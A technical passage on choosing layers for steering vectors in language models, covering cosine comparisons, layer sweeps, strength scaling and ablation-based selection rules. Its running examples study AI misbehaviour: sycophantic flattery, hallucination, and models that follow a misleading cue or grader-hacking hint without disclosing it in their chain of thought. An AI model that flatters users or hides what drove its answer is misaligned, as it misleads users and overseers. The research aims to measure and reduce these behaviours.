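An experiment at layer 20 could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would add the layer 13 and layer 20 directions separately, each scaled to the same fraction of the residual stream's typical length. If only the layer 20 direction worked, the direction representing the behaviour would have changed between the two layers. If neither worked at any reasonable strength, layer 20 would be a poor place to intervene. The 2023 results show that one vector can be useful across a range of layers in this model, but they don't establish that it is a general representation of the behaviour.

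### Comparing what two vectors do by the last layer

A researcher can compare two steering vectors by the changes they cause in later layers, instead of comparing the vectors directly. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained each vector separately at a single layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers while all the model's weights stayed frozen. Because the vectors were trained separately and are not differences of means, the derivation above doesn't apply, and vectors at neighbouring layers don't have to be similar.

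In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a steering vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to between 35% and 40% at most layers. A vector at an early layer might work by turning into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model. To check this, Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without each vector, subtracted the two hidden states at every later layer, and compared the difference with the vector trained at that layer.

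The shifts soon stopped resembling the later vectors. The shift from adding the layer 14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector at layer 15, 0.23 with the one at layer 17 and 0.11 with the one at layer 20. Yet by the end of the model, the average shifts from every pair of injection layers except the last had a cosine of at least 0.75, although they still formed two groups, one from layers 0 to 17 and the other from layers 18 to 26. Nearly perpendicular vectors added at different layers can therefore push the model's final state in similar directions.

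The last layer's vector was the outlier, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others, because it works by a different mechanism. No later layers process it, so it acts directly on the token scores, mainly raising the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead recovered about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain.

But similar final shifts didn't guarantee similar accuracy. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, although their final shifts were in the group with cosines of at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues traced the low accuracy to a normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which limited the vectors' effect. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it wouldn't reveal a shift that pointed the right way but was too small.

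Researchers could use the same test on difference-of-means directions. It takes more compute than the cosine matrix because it requires running the model with each intervention, but it compares the directions' effects inside the model and not just the vectors.

### Low similarity with the same effect

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested how well similarity predicts behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it in their written reasoning. To steer models towards mentioning the cue, they computed difference-of-means directions from responses that mentioned it and responses that did not.

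They built one vector for each cue and each set of questions. For each, they picked the layer where a simple classifier best predicted whether the response mentioned the cue, so the vectors came from different depths. With the Stanford cue held fixed, these were the cosines for Gemma 3 12B on three question sets, called BBH, GPQA and MMLU, and on all three pooled:

| Source | BBH (layer 3) | MMLU (layer 10) | GPQA (layer 15) | Pooled (layer 27) |
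|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (layer 3) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| MMLU (layer 10) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPQA (layer 15) | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Pooled (layer 27) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The vectors from layers 10, 15 and 27 align well with one another, but the vector from layer 3 aligns with none of them. Two of its three cosines with the others are still several times the chance level, so a cosine above chance is weak evidence that two vectors align.

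A separate comparison used four cues on GPQA. The vectors from layers 12, 15 and 41 had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, with the highest between layers 15 and 41. The vector from layer 7, for a cue about hacking the grader, was not aligned with any of them.

In both comparisons, the vectors come from different sets of texts as well as different layers. The vectors for the professor cue and an "unethical insider tip" cue aligned despite both differences, so high agreement is still informative. Low agreement is harder to interpret because either difference could cause it. The pooled vector also shares texts with the other three, which probably raises some of its cosine similarities with them.

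The layer seems the more likely cause of the layer 7 outlier. Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors, all at layer 24, from templated responses that either mentioned or ignored each cue. The grader-hacking vector from this set had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the other three. The evidence isn't conclusive, because templated responses to different cues may resemble one another more than the model's own responses do.

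Early layers are plausible outliers because their activations may still reflect individual words more than the behaviour. To check for this, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares each layer's steering vector with every token embedding and keeps the highest cosine. The early vectors closely resembled token embeddings in a Llama model but not in a Qwen model. This check takes little compute and can be run on any early outlier, but it needs a higher threshold than a single cosine would, because the maximum over 128,000 random tokens in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.07 by chance. The pattern also varies in the data from Nguyen and colleagues. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the pooled vector from layer 3 had a cosine of 0.64 with the BBH vector from layer 9.

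The outlier from layer 3 of Gemma 3 12B still raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 10 percentage points on BBH questions. It also raised this share on MMLU, although its cosine with the vector from MMLU was only 0.04. Two further vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues optimised directly, were nearly perpendicular to the differences of means at the same layer, with cosines no larger than 0.04, but had effects similar to those of the other vectors on each question set. By contrast, Qwen 3.5 9B's vectors for different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did little on two of the three sets.

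Zeng and colleagues found a similarly loose relationship when they applied steering vectors from text to images and vice versa. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and how well the vectors transferred was 0.38. For transfer from text to images, it was 0.76 in one model and −0.27 in another. These vectors came from different types of data rather than different layers, so the results don't apply directly to comparisons between layers, but they are another reason to test vectors by steering with them instead of relying on cosine similarity.

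### Choosing candidates from the matrix

A stable band is still useful for planning tests. If layers 14 to 20 all have cosines above 0.95 with one another, steering with all seven directions would mostly repeat the same experiment. A researcher can instead take one direction from the middle of the band and add it at each of the seven layers. Any difference in effect then comes from the layer or from the direction's size relative to the residual stream. For ablation, it is safer to keep several directions from the band, since even at a cosine of 0.95, removing one direction leaves 31% of another's length.

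How to treat an outlier depends on its layer. A direction from an early layer may reflect particular words, and one from the last layer may only change which token comes next. An outlier in the middle of an otherwise stable band is more suspicious because, by the derivation, the layer before it must have written a large difference and the layer after it must have undone much of it. The first thing to rule out is a mistake in the code, such as reading the wrong token or taking an activation from before the layer's output was added. If the outlier remains, it should be tested causally alongside a direction from the band, because its low cosine doesn't show that it will fail.

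## Testing each layer by adding its direction

Cosine similarities can narrow down the candidates, but a researcher has to intervene to learn whether a direction changes the model's behavior. In a layer sweep, the researcher adds each layer's direction at that layer and compares the effects.

### Running a sweep

Suppose the behaviour is sycophancy, the model has 32 layers, and the researcher has already chosen a source position. The sweep then goes as follows:

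1. Divide the texts into one set for computing directions and another for measuring their effects.
2. Compute the difference-of-means direction at every layer from the first set.
3. Measure how often the unsteered model gives the sycophantic answer on the held-out prompts.
4. Add one layer's direction at that layer and measure again on the same prompts, then subtract it and measure a third time. Repeat for every layer.
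5. At the layers that look promising, let the model write full answers and check that they are still fluent.
6. Plot the effect against the layer and choose from the middle of a plateau, meaning a run of neighbouring layers that all work well.

The held-out prompts matter because a direction partly reflects incidental features of the texts it was computed from, so it tends to work better on those texts. Multiple-choice prompts reduce the compute the sweep needs. With 50 questions, two signs and 32 layers, the researcher runs the model 3,200 times without generating any text, because only the probabilities of the two answer letters are needed.

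A multiple-choice sweep can't detect whether steering has damaged the model's writing. Steering may shift probability from B to A as intended while leaving the model unable to write a coherent paragraph. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made open-ended answers worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited the range of multipliers.

The unsteered measurement in step 3 is needed because the gap between adding and subtracting a direction doesn't show whether adding it increases the behavior. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B at layer 13, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 60% with the sycophancy direction added and 56% with it subtracted, but 63% without steering. Adding the direction therefore made the model slightly less sycophantic on these questions. For the preference for immediate rewards, the same test gave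 44% with the direction subtracted, 49% without steering and 66% with it added, which is the expected order.

Choosing from a plateau, a run of neighbouring layers with similar effects, guards against noise. If each of 50 answers were scored as sycophantic or not, the standard error of a share near one half would be √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. Using the same questions at every layer makes comparisons more precise than this, but a two-point lead over the second-best layer is still weak evidence that a layer is better. Neighbouring layers usually have similar directions, so they should have similar effects. If layers 12 to 15 all raise sycophancy by about 20 points, and layer 22 raises it by 23 points while layers 21 and 23 have no effect, layer 13 or 14 is the safer choice. Picking the highest of 32 noisy results also exaggerates the effect, so the chosen layer needs a final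 test on fresh prompts.

### The 2023 sweep and the layer that others borrowed

Panickssery and colleagues ran a well-known layer sweep in 2023 on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and the preference for immediate rewards, using 50 held-out multiple-choice questions for each. At every layer, they added the direction with multipliers of 1 and −1. In the 7B model, the effect peaked at layer 13 and adjacent layers for all seven behaviours. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

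The 7B model has 32 layers and the 13B model has 40, so the peak is about 41% of the way through the 7B model and 35–38% of the way through the 13B model. Neither the layer number nor the relative depth was exactly the same in both models, even though they are from the same family.

Later researchers have used layer 13 without repeating the sweep. Braun and colleagues took it from Tan and colleagues (2024) to compare prompt formats on 36 datasets, and mostly used a multiplier of 1. Layer 13 is a sensible first guess because the model and question format match those of the original sweep. However, that sweep covered only seven behaviours, and the 36 datasets also include personality traits and attitudes to politics and ethics.

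Braun and colleagues found that steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. They conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction, because the differences computed from individual pairs are more scattered in the less steerable datasets. But they measured both the steering and the scatter at layer 13, the layer they borrowed, so their experiment can't distinguish a behaviour whose direction becomes coherent only at layer 17 from one that never has a coherent direction. Sweeping the layers for the six least steerable datasets would distinguish the two cases.

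In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, and found that steering worked best at different layers for different concepts. They criticize fixed-layer studies in general because a poor score at one layer and strength can mean either that the concept is hard to steer or that it steers better at another setting.

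This seems to conflict with the 2023 sweep, where all seven behaviours peaked at around the same layer. The test format may explain the difference. Panickssery and colleagues read every direction at an answer letter and measured every effect on the choice between two letters, so the shared peak could partly reflect the depth at which Llama 2 selects a letter. Robertson and colleagues judged open-ended answers, which depend on more than a single choice. If this explanation is right, layer 13 is a better default for multiple-choice tests of this model than for steering its open-ended answers.

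### One multiplier gives different pushes at different layers

Panickssery and colleagues concede that using the same multiplier at every layer could have skewed their ranking of layers, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. An added vector with a norm of 5 is 10% of the size of a residual stream vector with a norm of 50, but only 2.5% of the size of one with a norm of 200.

The relative size matters because, in most current models, the attention and feed-forward parts rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. The simplified equations in the opening section leave out this step. If an added vector makes up 2.5% of the residual stream before rescaling, it makes up about 2.5% of the next part's input, whatever its original length.

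If n(l) is the mean length of the residual stream at layer l, the relative push is

ρ(l) = |α| × ‖r(l)‖ / n(l)

where ‖r(l)‖ is the length of the direction at that layer. The formula shows that a growing residual stream doesn't always weaken later pushes. The raw difference of means may grow as well, and if both grow at the same rate, one multiplier gives the same relative push everywhere. Panickssery and colleagues gave their vectors a standard length across behaviours but kept the natural differences in length between layers. How far their ranking is skewed depends on how ‖r(l)‖ / n(l) changed with depth.

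These invented numbers show how large the differences could be:

| Layer | Mean length of residual stream | Length of direction | Push at α = 1 | α needed for a 10% push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 1 |
| 16 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.83 |
| 24 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4 |

A sweep with α = 1 would give layers 8 and 16 a fair comparison and layer 24 a quarter of their push.

To correct for this, a researcher can choose a fraction ρ and set the strength at each layer to

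α(l) = ρ × n(l) / ‖r(l)‖

This takes no more steered runs than a fixed multiplier, and it makes results easier to compare between models. The researcher measures the lengths n(l) by running the unsteered model on ordinary prompts, ideally averaging over the same kind of tokens that they will steer.

Equal fractions still don't guarantee a fair comparison between layers. Activations might vary widely along the sycophancy direction at layer 24 but very little at layer 8. A 10% push would then keep activations within their normal range at layer 24 but move them far outside it at layer 8. If repeating the sweep at 5%, 10% and 20% changes the ranking of layers, each layer needs its own strength.

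### Searching over layer and strength together

Panickssery and colleagues found the best layer at a constant multiplier and then tried other multipliers only at that layer, so they would have missed a layer that works best at three times the strength. A joint search can avoid this by trying several strengths at each layer and keeping the best combination.

The score in a joint search has to count fluency as well as the behaviour, or the search will favour strengths that produce the target words and little else. One way to do this is to find the highest strength at each layer that keeps the text coherent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with a binary search, using a grader model to judge coherence. The limits didn't depend much on the grader, with a correlation of 0.93 between those found with two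 grader models, although one grader was slightly more lenient. They varied more with the steered model and were generally lower for smaller models, so a strength from one model isn't a safe default for another.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how steering one behaviour affects others, uses a fixed grid. It tries every second layer from the 25th to the 80th percentile of depth and, for methods that add a direction, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. A 32-layer model has about nine such layers, which with six non-zero coefficients gives 54 combinations. The search discards any combination that changes outputs on unrelated prompts too much, as measured by KL divergence, and keeps the remaining one with the best validation score.

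This grid is a reasonable compromise, but it can miss good settings. Testing every second layer loses little on a plateau, where neighbouring layers behave alike. The whole-number coefficients are a larger risk, because a strength of 1 may be too weak and 2 may already damage the text. The range also excludes the push of 4 that layer 24 needed in the invented example. The depth limits rule out the last fifth of the model before any test. This probably saves time for most behaviours, but Siu and colleagues can't tell from this grid whether one of their targets is an exception.

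Robertson and colleagues limit each search to 50 trials. Each trial tests one combination of layer and strength, and the model has to write answers for a judge model to score. The search can choose from nine strengths, from 0.5 to 4.5, at every layer. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their three models, has 80 layers and therefore 720 combinations, so 50 trials cover 7% of them.

They chose each trial with a tree-structured Parzen estimator, an algorithm that looks for settings that resemble the good past trials and not the others. With the same budget, the estimator found strong settings more reliably than a grid search with fixed intervals. They then restricted the search to the 15 layers where the differences of individual pairs agreed most closely in direction. They could calculate this agreement without steering the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, this restriction left 135 combinations.

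The restriction cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 across the three models. Each run was measured against its own best score, so the restricted search could have looked faster because its best score was lower. This doesn't seem to have happened, because the best score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average and rose in 58% of runs.

The smaller search space may explain more of the saving than the search algorithm does. The researchers used Optuna, which picks its first ten trials at random by default. If they kept that setting, the average restricted search reached the 95% mark before the algorithm began using earlier results to choose trials. A researcher without Optuna might therefore get much of the benefit by trying random combinations from a well-chosen set of layers.

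The restriction clearly hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, and the worst lost 10.8 points. Robertson and colleagues ranked the layers by activations from the end of the prompt but steered with directions averaged over the response. Most of the failures occurred because the top-ranked layers differed between these two kinds of activation. The researchers recommend checking for this mismatch beforehand and searching more layers when it appears.

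For some concepts, many neighbouring layers and strengths worked, while for others a small change in either made the results much worse. A coarse sweep is enough for concepts with a wide working range. When a sweep finds no such range, it is worth testing intermediate strengths at the better layers before giving up on the direction.

### The most readable layer may not be the best one to steer

Two recent studies found that the best layer for steering can differ from the one where the concept is easiest to read. Researchers usually measure readability by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations and seeing how accurately it separates the two contrastive sets. Choosing a layer by this accuracy would save a lot of testing, but it could miss the best layer for steering.

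In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different training losses. To steer sentiment, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, and shifted the features that best distinguished positive from negative film reviews. They steered three neighbouring layers at a time, at strengths from −3 to 3, and measured the swing, which is the difference between strengths −3 and 3 in the share of texts that a classifier rated positive.

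| Model | Layers steered | Accuracy of linear classifier | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 |
| MDLM | 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 78.6–81.3% | 38.8 |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 81.8–82.4% | 90.8 |

In MDLM, steering at layers 5–7 moved sentiment most, although the classifier was a point or two more accurate at later layers. Zhou and colleagues call this a stark dissociation, but a more cautious reading is that accuracy was nearly flat across these layers and so couldn't help choose between them. In SEDD, steering worked far better at the layers where the classifier was more accurate.

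Steering MDLM at layers 5–7 also damaged the text more than steering it at layers 9–11. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. Over the range of strengths, perplexity varied from 42 to 51 for layers 5–7 and from 40 to 43 for layers 9–11. The early layers may simply have received a larger effective push, which changed both the sentiment and the fluency more. Raising the strength at layers 9–11 until perplexity also reached 51 would give a fairer comparison.

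Minder and colleagues found a clearer split between the best layer for reading a direction and the best layer for steering with it. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on documents containing false facts about topics such as baking cakes. Their direction is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. They tested it at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth. To read the direction, they converted it into token scores and measured the share of the top 20 tokens that related to the fine-tuning topic. This share rose with depth up to the last layer. They measured steering by how closely the output resembled the fine-tuning documents, and it worked best at the middle layer and got worse after it. Their method adjusts the steering strength to what the model tolerates, so unequal strength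 across layers is a less likely explanation here than in MDLM.

Part of this split comes from how they read the direction. The matrix that produces token scores is trained to work on the last layer's output, so it decodes directions from late layers more easily, even when earlier ones contain the same information.

The depth at which a concept seems to appear can depend on the method used to detect it. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model an image of a dog on grass through an added vision component. When they applied the output matrix to each of the model's 78 layers, the parts of the image showing the dog were decoded as "dog" only from the middle layers on. With a Jacobian lens, which accounts for the remaining layers by calculating how a small change at one layer would affect each token's final score, the same parts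 were decoded as "dog" from layer 12. A linear classifier could already separate the dog from the background before the first layer, and none of the later layers improved it much.

Information can remain in the residual stream after the model has finished using it, so even a perfect measure of readability wouldn't show whether changing the information at a given layer affects the model's behavior. For example, a classifier at layer 25 can detect sycophancy that the model computed at layer 12, but changing that information at layer 25 has no effect if no later layer uses it.

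### Do later layers leave too little computation?

Zhou and colleagues attribute MDLM's results to the distance to the output. A change at layers 5–7 passes through several more layers, which can amplify it, while a change at layers 9–11 goes through little or no further processing. The same idea might explain the results from Minder and colleagues. If distance to the output were the main reason, steering should get steadily weaker with depth, and models with the same number of layers should show a similar pattern.

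SEDD is strong evidence against an explanation based only on the number of layers left. It has the same 12 layers as MDLM, yet its swing more than doubles when the steering moves from layers 5–7 to layers 8–10. LLaDA, a larger diffusion model with 32 layers, responded most strongly at layer 26, where steering that layer alone produced a swing of 67 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training loss determines where steering works best, which is also hard to reconcile with that explanation.

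Adding a direction earlier leaves more layers to process it, but this does not always seem to improve steering. Minder and colleagues got better steering at 50% of depth than at 25%. This is weaker evidence because their test changed the direction along with the layer, and the direction at 25% may have been poor. Sinii and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate reasoning vector for each layer. At most layers, the vectors worked about equally well, whether more than 20 layers remained or fewer than 10.

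Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering a model at layer 9, chosen because linear classifiers for all the study's domains performed close to their best there. The researchers used the classifier's weights as the direction and found no change in the model's behaviour. They could measure the effect at layer 9, but it faded within a few layers. They suspect self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. Steering over a range of layers made the effect last until the output. This also adds more in total, so it would be useful to compare it with steering at a single layer using the same total strength.

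Another possibility is that later layers stop using the tokens the researcher changes. *Line of Sight* (2025) tests this in a model that takes both images and text. Adding a vector of fixed size at the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. Setting the whole residual stream at those tokens to zero ruined the model's answers at early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. By then the model had already moved what it needed to other tokens, so the remaining computation, though substantial, no longer used the image tokens. This explanation should apply less when researchers steer every token of the reply, because the model then predicts each next word from a token they have changed.

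Counting the remaining layers also leaves out the effect of generated text on what follows. Each word a chat model writes goes back in at the first layer and influences everything after it, so a late-layer push that makes a reply begin with "What a wonderful poem" can shape the rest of the answer through all the model's layers. Diffusion models similarly feed their partly finished text back in at every step. A sweep that scores only the next token, as a multiple-choice test does, doesn't measure this effect and may underrate late layers for open-ended steering.

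A researcher can investigate why a late layer steers badly by adding the direction to each layer at the same relative strength and tracking the difference between the steered and unsteered runs at each later layer. If the difference shrinks quickly, later layers are counteracting it, and steering at several layers may help. If it persists but the answers don't change, the later layers aren't using that information, and an earlier layer is a better choice. If a larger addition does change the answers, the original sweep was too weak at that depth.

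## Testing each candidate by removing its direction

To test whether a model uses a candidate direction when it flatters someone without being steered, a researcher removes the direction and checks whether the flattery persists. A layer sweep can show that adding the direction makes the model more sycophantic, but this doesn't answer the question, because a large addition might produce flattery through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Arditi and colleagues built their selection rule for refusal around the removal test, but it suits any behaviour that a researcher can measure from the model's next-token probabilities.

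### The selection rule

The rule needs a fast measure of the behaviour. For sycophancy, the researcher could ask "Is my poem good?" and list the tokens that usually begin a flattering answer, such as "Yes". If B is this set of tokens and p(t) is the probability of token t right after the prompt, the total is

P = Σ p(t), summed over t in B

and the measure is the log-odds of P, which is above 0 when P is more than half. Arditi and colleagues needed only one or two tokens for each family of models, because a chat model tends to open its refusals with the same few words.

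The researcher also needs two sets of validation prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that doesn't. Arditi and colleagues dropped any prompt where the unmodified model's log-odds were already on the wrong side of zero. This filter matters because the rule uses the final log-odds, not how far they moved. If neutral prompts started at +0.3, a direction that did nothing would pass the addition test.

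The researcher then makes three measurements for every candidate:

1. Ablate the direction at every layer and token position on the prompts that bring out the behaviour, and record the average log-odds.
2. Add the direction once at its source layer on the neutral prompts, and record the average log-odds.
3. Ablate the direction on the neutral prompts, and record the average KL divergence from the unmodified model at the last prompt token.

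The rule picks the candidate with the lowest log-odds in step 1, provided that it meets three conditions:

- The log-odds in step 2 are above 0.
- The KL divergence in step 3 is below 0.1.
- The source layer is in the first 80% of the model's depth.

With 32 prompts in each validation set, this takes 96 short runs per candidate, or 14,880 for the 155 usable candidates in the opening section's example. The model never has to write a full answer. Arditi and colleagues report that the whole selection took about an hour for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

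### What each condition excludes

The addition condition excludes directions that are necessary for the behaviour but don't produce it on their own. Suppose a candidate represents "the user has said how they feel about their work". The model might flatter users only when this information is present, so ablating the direction would sharply reduce sycophancy. But adding it to a neutral prompt wouldn't produce flattery, because a model can represent how someone feels without agreeing with them.

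Ablating a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests are needed because a direction can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model has two directions that can each produce flattery independently, adding either one will trigger it, but ablating only one leaves the other working.

The KL condition excludes directions whose removal changes too much of the model's other behavior. Ablation can lower the log-odds of a flattering answer by damaging the model so badly that it no longer answers the question, and a damaged model will usually behave differently on neutral prompts too. A KL divergence of 0.1 is still a noticeable change. For example, two equally likely tokens could shift to about 71% and 29%, or a token with a probability of 95% could fall to about 79%.

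An average below 0.1 can also hide severe damage on a few prompts. If one token's probability falls from 90% to 20% and another's rises from 10% to 80%, the divergence is about 1.15. Two such prompts among 32, with the other 30 at 0.01, give an average of 0.08, and the candidate passes. The researcher should look at the worst prompts as well as the average.

If the neutral prompts include requests for feedback, removing a sycophancy direction ought to change the answers, and the KL condition would penalise the direction for this intended effect.

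The depth condition addresses a weakness in the log-odds measure. Close to the output, a direction may do little more than raise the score of a particular token. If that token is "Yes", ablating the direction would lower the measured sycophancy without changing the model's tendency to flatter, and the model might open with "Absolutely" instead. The other two conditions don't rule out such a direction, because adding it does produce "Yes" and removing it barely affects neutral prompts where "Yes" was never a likely answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore excluded the last fifth of the layers, to keep the search to what they call higher-level features. The logit lens, which reads directions through the output matrix, favours late layers for much the same reason.

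### A worked example with five candidates

The example below uses invented numbers for five candidates from a 32-layer model. With no intervention, the model's log-odds of a flattering answer are +2.6 on prompts that invite flattery and −2.8 on neutral ones.

| Source layer | Log-odds after ablation | Log-odds after addition | KL divergence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.1 | +0.5 | 0.02 | Passes, but ablation does little |
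| 14 | −3.0 | +2.2 | 0.05 | Chosen |
| 17 | −3.8 | −0.4 | 0.04 | Fails on addition |
| 20 | −4.5 | +1.9 | 0.16 | Fails on KL divergence |
| 28 | −6.0 | +3.0 | 0.06 | Fails on depth |

The depth limit is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, which excludes layer 28. Layers 17 and 20 each fail one other condition, leaving layers 8 and 14. Layer 14 is the choice under the rule because ablating its direction lowers the log-odds much further.

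Three candidates had a stronger ablation effect than the winner, and each failed only one condition. The rule would pick layer 20 with a KL limit of 0.2, layer 28 with a depth limit of 90%, and layer 17 if addition only had to bring the log-odds above −0.5. A stricter KL limit of 0.04 would leave only the layer 8 direction, and ablating it hardly reduces sycophancy. The rule has no minimum for the ablation effect, so it can return a nearly useless direction when nothing better passes. Requiring the log-odds after ablation to be below 0 would prevent this.

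The thresholds, including the limit of 0.1 on KL divergence, are conventions. In this example, the candidates differ less in probability than their log-odds might lead a reader to expect. Log-odds of −3.0, −4.5 and −6.0 correspond to probabilities of about 5%, 1% and 0.2%, compared with 93% before any intervention. Ablating the layer 14 direction already removes most of the behaviour, so it is a reasonable choice over the layer 20 direction, which removes four more percentage points but has three times the side effect.

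Layer 17 may have failed the addition test because its vector is too short. The rule adds each direction at its natural length, so a short vector makes only a small change to the activations. Adding the layer 17 direction again at 1.5 times the strength would test this. If the log-odds rise well above 0, layer 17 is a serious candidate, since ablating its direction has a stronger effect than ablating layer 14's and a slightly smaller side effect. The researcher would then need to check the side effects of adding the direction, because the rule measures KL divergence only under ablation.

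The rule also ranks candidates by ablation and uses addition only as a filter, which suits a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour. Someone who wants to induce it could instead rank candidates by the log-odds after addition and keep only those for which ablation brings the log-odds below 0.

### How much the thresholds mattered in practice

Arditi and colleagues applied the rule to 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They computed each direction from 128 training prompts per class and tested it on 32 validation prompts per class. The chosen source layers ranged from 26% to 78% of the model's depth, with a median of 56%. With a range this wide, no single relative depth is a safe default, even for one behaviour.

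The chosen direction came from the last template token in 9 of the 13 models and from the fifth token from the end in three of the other four. In four models, then, a researcher who took directions only from the last token would have missed the one the rule chose. Siu and colleagues used only the last token in their 2026 benchmark, and they acknowledge that other positions might have given stronger control.

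The reported scores also give some idea of how close the winners came to the limits:

| Condition | Closest winner | Effect of a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence below 0.1 | 0.092 | A limit of 0.05 would exclude 8 of the 13 winners |
| Log-odds after addition above 0 | 0.13 | A minimum of 1 would exclude 1 winner |
| Source layer in first 80% of depth | 78% | A cap of 70% would exclude 1 winner |

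The KL limit therefore seems to have the most influence. Two winners had a divergence above 0.09, and with only 32 prompts, a different sample could have put either over the limit. These scores cover only the candidates that passed the limits, so they can't show what would happen with looser ones.

Siu and colleagues ran their grid search both with a KL limit of 0.1 and without one. For reducing agreement with prejudiced statements, the limit changed the chosen layer in only 1 of 15 cases across three models and five steering methods. For reducing invented answers to factual questions in Qwen2.5 7B, it changed the layer in three of five cases. With directional ablation, the choice moved from layer 9 without the limit to layer 15 with it. Both layers scored 13% on the validation questions, so in this case the limit did not worsen the result on the target behaviour.

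Dropping the limit made steering against hallucination more effective overall, but it often more than doubled the unintended changes on other benchmarks. This supports having a limit but doesn't show that 0.1 is the best value. For one combination of model, method and target, no candidate passed. In that case, the researcher can report that no candidate met the limit, or loosen the limit and disclose both that change and the side effects.

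### Why later layers can rewrite a removed component

After ablation at a single layer, later layers can write the component back, as mentioned earlier. To see how much can return, let c(l) be the component of the residual stream along r̂ at layer l, and u(k) what layer k adds. Then the component at the end of the model is

c(end) = c(14) + Σ r̂ᵀu(k), summed over the layers from 14 onwards

Ablating the direction at layer 14 sets its component there, c(14), to zero but does not remove what later layers add. If c(14) is 3 and later layers add another 5, the component normally ends at 8. After the ablation it still ends at 5, provided the later layers add the same amount as before.

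Later layers can often restore the component that was removed, because the information they need is still in the residual stream. Removing the sycophancy direction at layer 14 doesn't remove the user's words "I love my poem", and layer 15 can recompute from those words that the user would welcome praise. How much of the component returns depends on how much the later layers relied on the direction itself. If they only amplified the existing component, little will return.

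Ablating each candidate only at its own source layer would also bias the selection. More layers could restore a direction removed at layer 8 than one removed at layer 24, so the layer 24 direction could look more necessary even if the model used both equally. Ablating every candidate at all layers removes this difference.

### Removing a direction for clarifying questions

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested whether a direction was necessary for the ordinary behaviour of asking the user a clarifying question instead of answering. The prompts requested help with everyday tasks but specified a tone or emphasis that was slightly off, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of 100 such prompts and answered the rest.

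Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at the last prompt token, with the 100 prompts divided into two halves. The direction from one half was tested on the other, and then the halves swapped roles. The direction came from layer 40 of 80, and the ablation removed it at all 80 layers. For each half, the model wrote 50 answers without intervention, 50 with the direction removed and 50 with a random direction removed, making 300 answers in total. A panel of six language models classified each whole answer. These are the numbers of answers that asked for clarification:

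| Prompts tested | No intervention | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Other half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

On one half, the model stopped asking for clarification on 14 prompts and started asking on 2. On the other half, it stopped on 18 and started on none. The two halves also gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

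Adding the direction at layer 40 also worked, raising the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86% at the largest strength, where the added vector was about as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. Subtracting it at the same strength reduced the share to zero, while ablation left 9 and 5 questions in the two halves. This difference makes sense because a large subtraction can push the component along the direction far below zero, while ablation only sets it to zero. Ablation therefore better shows how much the model normally depends on the direction. In this case, the model seems to depend on it heavily but not completely.

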